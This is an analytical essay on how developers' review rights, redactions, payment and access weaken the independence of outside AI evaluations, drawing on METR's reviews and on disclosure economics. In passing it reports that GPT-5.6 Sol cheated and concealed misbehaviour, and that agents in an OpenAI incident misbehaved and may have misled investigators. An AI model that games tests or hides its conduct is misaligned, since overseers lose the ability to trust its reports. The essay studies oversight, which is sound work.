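METR applied its four tests again in the March review. Anthropic had cut five passages and explained each cut in a footnote, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR thought these reasons were mostly right, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Overall, METR wrote, the redacted information did not have a large influence on its conclusions.

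During Anthropic's review of METR's text, METR reworded one minor issue so that it revealed less about the changes in scale and training between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR disclosed this in its appendix and said that the lost information was "not load-bearing" for any major conclusion, but did not say which issue it had reworded. One minor issue in the published review is that the changes in scale and training were plausibly too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the newer one. If this is the reworded passage, readers know less about how large the changes were, and so about how seriously to take the objection.

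Two months later METR reviewed another Anthropic report, and this time it wrote "No redactions happened" about its own text. Anthropic's section on automated research also had no redactions for METR to comment on. But Anthropic had based much of its argument on private evidence that it only summarised, so it had no need to redact the details. METR states in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

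One of those summaries shows how much a summary can leave out. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it had surveyed believed that Opus 4.6 met its threshold, which was roughly whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR saw the questionnaire, on which the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1 per cent. METR also learned that one participant had never directly answered that the model fell short. METR published these problems and expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the participant. Without METR's review, readers would have had no sign that the summary left anything out.

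### What a redaction statement covers

In a redaction statement, an evaluator says publicly whether anything removed was important to its conclusions. METR put one at the top of its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, declaring that none of the four companies had removed anything "important to our conclusions", apart from what the report noted explicitly. If METR had thought otherwise, it could have issued a "qualified" statement, one that declares an exception.

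The footnote is less reassuring. In it, METR says that it noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction "highly relevant" to its conclusions about risk, and it calls this a subjective judgement. It also says that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it neither qualified its statements nor noted these cuts elsewhere in the text. Readers know about them only because METR described them in general terms.

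"Highly relevant" sounds like a stricter standard than "important". METR may have meant the same thing by both, but if not, it could have left fairly important cuts unmentioned. The admission also suggests that the missing details supported METR's claims, one of the main ones being that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments. A sceptical reader of the public report would therefore have seen a weaker case for that claim than METR had.

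METR used a similar statement for its August report on the Hugging Face incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an online summary of that report, METR wrote that, with the exceptions it noted, OpenAI had redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This version is clearer because it names the company that made the redactions, but it covers only removed information. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and readers can't learn from the redaction statement whether those changes were trivial or substantial.

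### Can readers rely on "the conclusions did not change"?

METR has said in several reports that a developer's review did not change its conclusions. It is the outside body best placed to know, because it has seen the text before and after review. But it also wrote the reports, and its judgement of what matters may differ from a reader's. A biologist reading the gpt-oss review might care more about whether OpenAI had altered its criteria than about METR's overall tally of recommendations. METR also remembers the missing evidence, so it may not notice how weak an argument looks to someone who never saw it.

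The evaluator has also signed the agreement that keeps the missing text secret, so it can't show anyone why a cut didn't matter. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's assurance that nothing important had changed was part of a post that OpenAI had to approve. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced the assurance, but METR would also have needed OpenAI's permission to publish a statement that the review had damaged its report. The Anthropic reviews of 2026 were better in this respect because METR could say whether any redactions had happened, although Anthropic still had a general veto over publication.

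METR's assurance in the note on GPT-5.6 Sol is also limited to changes "based on their review", so it doesn't cover any wording METR chose before sending the draft. An evaluator that expects a company to object to "serious gaps" may write "areas for improvement" in its first draft, then truthfully report that the company changed nothing. Nobody outside METR can tell how often this happens, but the footnote to the Frontier Risk Report shows that METR held some things back before the companies saw the text. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

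Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good editing, but readers would want to know whether METR would have been as strict with an equally weak claim favorable to a company. The decision to leave out comparisons is harder to dismiss as good editing, because a customer choosing between two developers might want them. METR's redaction statement covers neither omission, since no company had to remove anything.

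METR replies, as Sato put it for GPT-5, that such review is reasonable for work not offered as formal oversight. In its notes on the two later OpenAI models, METR adds that it supports trying evaluations "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". This is a good defence of METR's decision to accept cuts. If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic might never have shared its estimates of effective compute, and the public would have had no outside opinion on them.

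The argument that the report is not oversight, and that more disclosure would add friction, is a weaker defence of unmarked cuts. A missing detail could change a reader's mind whether or not the report counts as oversight, and a general note about what kinds of detail are missing would add little friction. METR accepts part of this criticism. It stands by the conclusions of the Frontier Risk Report, but says future assessments should have clearer standards than its pilot did for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

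## What a reader can infer when a statement could have been blocked or reworded

Readers who know what a developer had the power to do to a statement can work out how far to trust it, even if they can't see what the developer cut or changed. They can use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

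In an invented example, a new AI model has a 70% chance of being safe. An evaluator tests it and reports either favourably or adversely. The evaluator reports favourably on 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Readers know these figures, and at first the developer has no review right.

Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 700 are safe and 300 are not. The evaluator reports favourably on 630 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones. Of these 690 favourable reports, 630 are right, so a favourable report raises the chance that a model is safe from 70% to about 91%. The other 310 reports are adverse and cover 70 safe models and 240 unsafe ones, so an adverse report lowers the chance to about 23%.

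Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. Before the test, the odds of safety are 7 to 3. A favourable report is 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (90% divided by 20%). Multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives 31.5 to 3, which is again 91%. Some of a developer's powers reduce the likelihood ratio, while others don't change it.

### When the developer can block a report

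Suppose the developer can block publication but can't change the wording, and that it blocks all 310 adverse reports and no favourable ones. The evaluator still publishes the same 690 favourable reports, so each still indicates a 91% chance that the model is safe. A reader who knows that the evaluator tested a model but sees no report can infer that the result was adverse. The chance of safety is then 23%, the same as if the report had been published. The developer can't mislead this reader by blocking the report, but the reader never sees the evidence or the evaluator's reasons.

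Now suppose that engagements are secret and happen half the time, whether or not the model is safe. Of the 1,000 models, 500 go untested, of which 350 are safe and 150 are not. The developer blocks adverse reports on 155 of the 500 tested models, 35 of them safe and 120 unsafe. The public therefore hears nothing about 655 models, of which 385 are safe. A model with no published report has about a 59% chance of being safe, only a little below the 70% the reader started with. If evaluators tested just one model in ten, that chance would be 68%, and readers would learn almost nothing from silence.

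A silent exit, such as the one METR offered companies in its Frontier Risk Report, can hide a developer's bad result, because readers can't distinguish the exit from the ordinary case in which nobody ran a test.

### When the developer can change the words

Suppose instead that the developer can't block anything but gets the evaluator to reword half of its adverse findings as favourable. This turns 155 adverse reports into favourable ones, 35 on safe models and 120 on unsafe ones. With the original 690, there are now 845 favourable reports, of which 665 concern safe models. A model with a favourable report therefore has about a 79% chance of being safe.

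When the chance that a favourably reviewed model is safe falls from 91% to 79%, the chance that it is unsafe more than doubles, from 9% to 21%. The adverse reports that are still published are as informative as before. If the developer got every adverse report reworded, all models would have favourable reports, and the chance that a given model is safe would be 70%, the same as without testing.

Readers also need more information to correct for rewording than for blocking. They can interpret a favourable report published under a veto without knowing how often the developer used it, but to interpret one that the developer may have reworded, they need to know how often rewording happens. The drafts that would show this are private.

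### When the developer can choose among evaluators

A developer can get a similar result without changing anyone's text. Suppose it hires three evaluators and releases a single favourable report whenever it receives any. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one evaluator misjudging a model doesn't make the others more likely to misjudge it.

A safe model gets at least one favourable report unless all three evaluators are wrong, which happens once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). All three report adversely on an unsafe model about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the developer has a favourable report to publish the other 49% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 700 of them safe, about 699 safe models and 146 unsafe ones would get at least one favourable report. A reader who sees a favourable report can therefore infer about an 83% chance that the model is safe. With ten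 evaluators, the chance would be only 72%. If the evaluators all made the same mistakes, hiring more of them would not help the developer, and the chance would stay at 91%.

The 83% is an average of very different cases. The chance of safety is over 99% if all three reports were favourable, but about 14% if only the published one was. A reader who doesn't know about the other two evaluators will put the chance at 91% in either case.

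| What the developer can do | Chance of safety after a favourable report | Chance of safety after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91% | No silence: every report comes out |
| Block, when readers know of the engagement | 91% | 23% |
| Block, when half of models get a secret engagement | 91% | 59% |
| Get half of adverse findings reworded | 79% | No silence: every report comes out |
| Release one favourable report from three known evaluators | 83% | Under 1% |

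A developer's power to block an evaluator's statement mainly reduces what readers can infer when no statement appears, while a power to reword it reduces what they can infer from the published text. If an evaluator can withdraw without saying so, the effect of blocking is hidden, because readers can't tell which missing statements should worry them.

In practice, the powers to block and to reword overlap when an evaluator softens its own draft for fear of a veto. If evaluators softened half of their adverse findings this way and developers blocked the rest, the probability would be 79% after a favourable report and still 23% after silence following a known engagement. A veto therefore leaves published reports as trustworthy as before only if the evaluator would rather publish nothing than change its wording.

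### Why economists read silence as bad news

The economic theory of disclosure began with sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they should conclude it is empty.

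Hiding the number therefore gains the seller nothing. The seller with the fullest box has a reason to reveal the number, then the seller with the next fullest has a reason to do the same to avoid being grouped with those still silent, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this process unravelling. It can work even if buyers don't have long experience with the seller, because they only have to ask who would benefit from saying nothing.

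In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of his several pieces of data but not misreport them. A salesman can always show all the data, so he won't settle for a vague report that leads buyers to undervalue the product. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so if they undervalue no product, they can't overvalue any either. They therefore value each product as they would if they had seen all the data, even when the report is vague.

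Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reader who knows that a developer hired three evaluators and can publish only one of their reports is in much the same position, and should be 83% confident in a favourable report. If the developer could publish as many reports as it liked but published only one, a favourable one, the reader should assume that the other two were adverse and be 14% confident.

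Both results require buyers to know that the seller has something to reveal. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggested studying a case where nobody can verify how much data the salesman has, but did not explore it.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not hurt the firm's future earnings if released. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has any news. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, restates the idea in terms of a seller, who can hide bad news by keeping quiet because sellers with no news can't prove that they have none. Buyers still take silence as somewhat bad news, but they no longer assume the worst.

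Dye's formula also explains the 59% figure. Let *p* be the chance that the seller has news and *G* the chance that such news is bad enough to withhold. The share of silent sellers who have no news is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *pG*). In the example, *p* is 50% and *G* is 31%, the share of all reports that are adverse. About 76% of silences therefore involve models that nobody tested, 70% of which are safe. The other 24% involve blocked reports, where 23% of the models are safe. The weighted average is 59%.

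The same reasoning applies when readers don't know how many reports exist. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trading record whose true length investors don't know, so its owner can leave out some low returns and present a shorter record. Similarly, a developer with one favourable report and two adverse ones can publish only the favourable one and appear to have hired one evaluator.

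Readers can sometimes infer from later events that a developer withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that managers reveal they were withholding information if investors learn bad news from elsewhere and the managers then release information showing that it is less bad than feared. If a journalist reported that a model had a dangerous flaw, and its developer responded with an old evaluation that rated the flaw as moderate, readers would learn that the developer had withheld the evaluation. But readers can make this inference only after someone else has found the problem.

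### How far AI evaluations fit the theory

Readers of AI evaluations are usually closer to Dye's investors than to Grossman's buyers, because they often don't know whether an evaluator has tested a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses an exit clause for evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The developer could block the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the engagement. In the example, that lowers the reader's estimate from 59% to 23%. The paper's recommendation that such evaluators publish at least quarterly would have a similar effect, since people would notice a missing report.

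Charnock, Williams and colleagues also warn that announcing only that a review took place could falsely reassure readers. If the developer was free to publish good results and chose not to, readers should be more worried. But if the contract ruled out publication from the start, readers can infer nothing about the result from the announcement, and the chance stays at 70%. So readers need to know the terms of the review as well as that it happened.

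The example also assumes that developers invite evaluators regardless of the findings they expect. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suspect that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. If so, untested models are less likely to be safe than tested ones, and the chance that a model is safe when no statement is published is below 59%.

Making every engagement visible could reduce how many take place. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) concludes that when evidence is expensive to gather, letting the audience watch the gathering can backfire, because the sender can then commit to gathering less. A developer that expected readers to hold unpublished findings against it might likewise hire fewer evaluators. However, the model assumes that senders can't hide evidence, and the paper leaves open that visible gathering could be better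 where they can. Hidden findings are the problem here, so the result is only a weak reason to keep engagements secret, though it is a reason to track how many take place.

The theory's ban on lying fits AI evaluations better, since an evaluator with a reputation to protect is unlikely to sign a plain falsehood. But the theory also requires statements that an outsider can verify. Grossman excluded claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can say precisely what "best" means. "Serious gaps" and "areas for improvement" are also too vague to verify, so a developer can get an evaluator to replace the first with the second without asking it to lie. A suspicious reader could treat "areas for improvement" as the worst result that anyone might describe in those words, just as Grossman's buyers read "at least six" as six. That would be unfair to evaluators who chose the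 words themselves, and readers can't tell which ones did.

Developers have done little to rule out blocking or rewording evaluators' statements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and gave all of them zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Companies may interfere less than their policies would allow, but readers had no commitment against interference to rely on.

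Publication can also harm an AI developer in ways it wouldn't harm a seller of apples, since a report may reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Suppose the developer in the example blocks all the adverse reports and also, to protect secrets, a tenth of the favourable ones. Silence after a known engagement then covers 133 safe models and 246 unsafe ones, so the chance that a model is safe is 35% instead of 23%. A developer with a bad result can say that it is protecting secrets. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that disclosure costs don't always prevent full disclosure, but readers in its model can only guess at the sender's costs, and some silence usually remains ambiguous.

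The theory also assumes that readers are as sceptical as they should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public rarely gets such feedback on AI evaluations, because blocked reports seldom come to light.

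Buyers did react to silence in another experiment, *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025). When the sellers could have had their goods certified but neither disclosed a certificate, buyers bought less than in a market without certification, though only if the goods were riskier. When the goods were better, over 90% of buyers bought regardless. People seem to read silence as bad news when they know a certificate was available and have something to lose, which is another reason to tell them about the engagement.

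Even if evaluators had to publish every result in full, the developer could still influence what they publish by affecting which tests they run. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor who must report everything an investigation finds but gets to design it. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The design that produces the most convictions implicates every guilty defendant and just under half of the innocent ones. Half of those implicated are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, which is 60% of defendants, despite judging the odds correctly.

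A developer can also make a favourable report less informative by keeping the most revealing questions out of scope. If the narrower tests led the evaluator to report favourably on 60% of unsafe models instead of 20%, a model with a favourable report would have a 78% chance of being safe, about the same as if the developer had got half of the adverse findings reworded.

### Findings that are neither favourable nor adverse

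Real evaluations mix favourable and adverse findings, as METR's critical review of Anthropic's section on automated research did. One of METR's objections was that the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On Anthropic's original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk was very low. It agreed with that conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. A summary could truthfully emphasise either METR's criticism of the original argument or its agreement with the conclusion.

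Bayes' rule works with any number of grades of result. Suppose the favourable reports in the example are either clean or mixed, with safe models getting a clean report 60% of the time and a mixed one 30% of the time, and unsafe models getting them 5% and 15% of the time. A clean report then implies a 97% chance that the model is safe, and a mixed one implies an 82% chance. If the developer gets every mixed report reworded as clean, a clean report implies only a 91% chance. Readers can therefore lose information through changes of emphasis and tone, even when no adverse finding is turned into a favourable one.

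The objection is stronger when a report covers several questions. Milgrom's method ranks news by what it implies about one unknown quantity, but the METR review was bad news about the quality of Anthropic's argument and fairly good news about the risk. Readers have to choose one question before they can work out what a blocked or reworded finding would have implied.

Readers also have to guess what the developer would want to hide, which depends on its audience. A finding that a model can complete very long tasks on its own may please customers and alarm a regulator. If the developer cares more about customers, it may block a report because the model did badly on such tasks, so the missing report could be weak evidence that the model is less dangerous. The 23% figure applies only where readers can be fairly sure that the developer would have published a reassuring safety result.

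## Payment and access as sources of influence

An evaluator may soften a text even when the developer has no power to change it. If the evaluator that found the 30 missed attacks has full editorial control, its director still has to choose between "serious gaps" and "areas for improvement". The director knows that the company supplied the model and the logs, and will decide next year whom to invite. Even if nobody at the company asks for anything, the director may pick the gentler phrase without noticing why.

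### What an evaluator can get from a developer

An evaluator that reports "serious gaps" in a company's AI system can lose its next contract with that company, even if it has already been paid for the test. The risk grows with the share of the evaluator's income that comes from that one client. In their Tech Policy Press article *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie make this point and warn against relying on regular contracts from a single AI company.

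A fee tied to the result is worse, because the evaluator's findings then affect its pay for the current report as well as its prospects for future work. Kalkar and colleagues would ban both bonuses for a clean result, which reward leniency, and bonuses for each failure found, which reward exaggeration.

Free computing credit lets an evaluator run the developer's models without paying. It is less tempting than cash, since the evaluator can normally spend it only with the developer that gave it. But it saves money the evaluator would otherwise have to raise, and the developer can stop providing it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies evaluation projects partly by who controls the resources. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the grant lasts, but credit from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's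 control, because the provider can withdraw it.

Present access means what the evaluator needs to finish its current work, such as an unreleased model, internal records and staff who answer questions. A company that dislikes an inquiry's direction can answer more slowly. That pressure fades once the evaluator has its evidence, but the evaluator still hopes for future invitations while it writes. Even an evaluator that takes no money may need those invitations.

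People also move between developers and evaluators. An evaluator's employee may hope to work for the developer one day, or may have worked there and still own shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so an assessor may gain if the company being assessed does well.

Conflict-of-interest statements usually cover money. MIT's research policy (2017), for instance, adds up what a person receives from one entity, including pay, sponsored travel and equity. A statement on that model would include fees, bonuses and shares, and might include computing credit if the evaluator treated it as income. It would normally leave out access and the hope of being invited back, which have no price, and a job someone only hopes to get. Brundage and colleagues go further on staff, calling for public registers of conflicts and a cooling-off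 period for people who move between auditor and company. Lead auditors could hold no direct equity in the company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose theirs. But a nonprofit evaluator could satisfy all of these rules and still depend on the developer for every unreleased model it tests.

### METR's policy and its admission

METR takes no money from AI companies. According to its funding page, it relies on donations from sources including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the EU's AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. Its published conflict-of-interest policy also contains a general commitment to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest.

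METR does accept "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and price the use of their models. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided them. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they subsidize its own work rather than only allowing it to test the providers' models. METR discloses this next to the statement that it takes no funding, which is the right place, but it doesn't give a total there, so readers can't compare the value of the tokens with its donations.

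METR has also acknowledged the influence of access. It wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this was a reason for offering the silent exit in the pilot and for setting "a relatively high bar for what redactions we pushed back on". METR therefore probably accepted some cuts that it would have contested if it had needed the companies less, though readers can't tell which ones. In practice, companies could redact somewhat more than their contracts alone would suggest.

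In the same passage, where it describes how relationships affected its work, METR mentions the weak or marginal unflattering claims that it left out. This suggests that METR was less likely to include a weak claim in the report if it would annoy a company.

METR may have got more evidence about the risk as a whole by avoiding comparisons between companies. Buck, a Redwood Research staff member who has written about third-party risk assessment on LessWrong, argues that comparable reports help press companies to behave better but give them more reason not to share information. On that view, METR gave up a useful kind of finding in exchange for the extra evidence. The trade may have been worth it, but METR made it on behalf of readers who might have preferred the comparison.

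METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions even so. But a reader commented on the Substack version of the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

### Evaluators that developers pay

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field finds a better mechanism. It refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests or expects to test, which stops a developer from disguising a bonus as a grant or investment. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer can't take part in evaluating it. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit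 corporation, a business with a stated public purpose.

These rules deal well with bonuses and employees' shares, but they don't address repeat business. A developer that disliked a report could hire a different evaluator next time. The published norms also omit the size of any fee and the share of Apollo's income that comes from each client. Readers would need to know that share to judge how much losing a client would hurt Apollo. Unlike METR, Apollo could lose fees as well as access, though its income doesn't depend entirely on donors.

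Epoch AI is a research group that builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI. Its *Support us* page says that most of its money comes from grants and donations, but that it also receives funding from large AI companies, such as Google. Epoch AI also partnered with OpenAI to create a mathematics benchmark. The page is useful to anyone who looks for it, but a sentence disclosing Google's funding beside a Google model's score would better serve someone reading that score.

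Large consultancies are now entering the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for, and add that disputes over what such evaluators may publish had already begun.

### The investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but the terms of the investigation show that OpenAI provided much else. A conflict-of-interest form that asked only about money would have recorded almost nothing.

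Two METR employees and a Redwood employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the two first planned, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. The seven agreed questions concerned events between 26 June and 13 July. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

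That was a reasonable question, and METR's answer was largely yes, since many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to solve as intended. But that answer is also convenient for the company whose agents misbehaved, because it puts part of the blame on the benchmark. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, criticises a similar arrangement at Pymetrics, a hiring-software company that helped decide what its auditors would ask. Three topics from METR's earlier post were out of scope: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

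The investigators couldn't query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They could read what it had written but couldn't test explanations by running it again under different conditions. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary.

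The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, mainly to run GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million for the last visit. METR says a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI help. OpenAI therefore supplied both the evidence and most of the tools for reading it. GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, and METR warned that it couldn't rule out that the model had misled METR.

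OpenAI could redact non-public information, which covered everything beyond the agreed outline of the terms. It used this power partly to limit quotations. The private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases so that readers could recognise them.

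Critics argued online that a report on these terms should not be called independent. They said OpenAI could cut what it disliked, and could also refuse access, withhold free tokens or invite nobody next time, yet still get credit for letting outsiders in. OpenAI did get that credit. It told readers of its own technical report that METR and Redwood would publish "an independent report", and METR used the word "independent" in the report's title.

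The investigators had already conceded much of the critics' factual case. In a footnote, METR repeats that it depends on strong relationships with companies, and adds that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outside researchers after future incidents. The investigators were "consciously aware" of this, and it affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, and say that OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and extra data.

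The second concern, encouraging openness, is more public-spirited than wanting to be invited back, because METR would have it even if it expected another group to do the next investigation. But both concerns give evaluators a reason to soften a report, and a developer that knows they will do so can count on it whatever their motive.

The critics are right to object to the word "independent", at least as most readers would understand it. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can judge the evidence and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer. They also require that evaluators can repeat their tests and sustain the work over time. The investigators couldn't run the model, so they couldn't reproduce its behaviour, and they said concern about developers' reactions had affected their drafting. A more accurate title would have been "Outside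 investigation, subject to OpenAI's redactions".

This doesn't mean readers should dismiss the findings. METR disclosed the scope, the missing model, the credit and its own mixed motives, so readers can give less weight to the parts of the report that these could most affect. METR had less room to be diplomatic when counting how many agents used the message board than when describing how alarming their behaviour was. OpenAI could still have influenced the count through the data it supplied, but METR checked the completeness of that data by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them.

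Redwood was also in a different position from METR. When a reader on LessWrong compared AI assessors with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron, Buck replied that Redwood is "mostly not in the bind you describe". Losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. An investigator from such an organisation may find it easier to insist on a sentence that is awkward for the developer, though in this case the Redwood investigator worked under the same terms as the other two.

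### Criticism despite dependence

METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research is the best evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it in public. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review and has supplied it with tokens, but METR wrote in May 2026 that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its coarse answer choices, small sample and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

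METR published two versions of the review, an original based on the text Anthropic first sent and an update that allowed for the changes Anthropic was expected to make. The update kept the main criticism, and METR advised readers to use the original. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have published only the update, or waited for the corrections and said less about what had needed correcting.

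Anthropic did not end its relationship with METR either. In September 2026, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and labelled it a partnership. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident a month after METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Neither company imposed the punishment that evaluators might fear.

These cases are a limited test because METR's overall verdicts were mild. METR disputed Anthropic's argument, but not the conclusion that the risk was very low. Criticism of that kind causes a developer some embarrassment, whereas a finding that a model was too dangerous to release could keep a product off the market. Neither case shows how a developer would treat an evaluator that published such a finding.

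### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

The best experiment on payment comes from environmental auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But everyone involved thought the system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, much less than the researchers estimated a proper one cost, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the readings they reported.

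The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
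- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how well their readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below that limit. Under the new arrangements, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

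Some audit firms worked in both groups, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that the same firms were still more truthful about plants that hadn't hired them. This makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest firms. It also counts against the idea, which the researchers take from earlier psychology research, that auditors who are close to their clients can't be impartial whatever the incentives.

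The regulator acted on the results. 3ie, the nonprofit that supported the study, reports in its summary, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, that a revised audit scheme dated January 2015 adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that each part needed the others. For example, without rechecks of the readings, a plant could have undermined the higher fee with a bribe. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, but they can't separate the effects of random assignment, pooled pay and rechecking.

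Rechecking would also be harder for AI. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later. A second team of AI evaluators, given the same access and the same version of the company's monitor, could repeat the 100 staged attacks and see whether about 30 got through, but it could not measure whether "serious gaps" was the right description. Also, a plant in Gujarat that refused to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas an AI developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop cooperating.

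### Separating who pays from who evaluates

*Outsider Oversight* draws on the Gujarat experiment to argue that companies should ideally neither choose nor pay their auditors. The usual way to do this is through a pooled fund, which collects money from companies and hires the evaluators.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. By their 2025 estimates, each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million. Even the lowest contribution would have covered the computing costs of about 25 investigations as compute-intensive as the one at OpenAI. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start the fund and that an independent nonprofit run it. This is probably the fastest way to raise the money, but companies could withdraw because participation would be voluntary.

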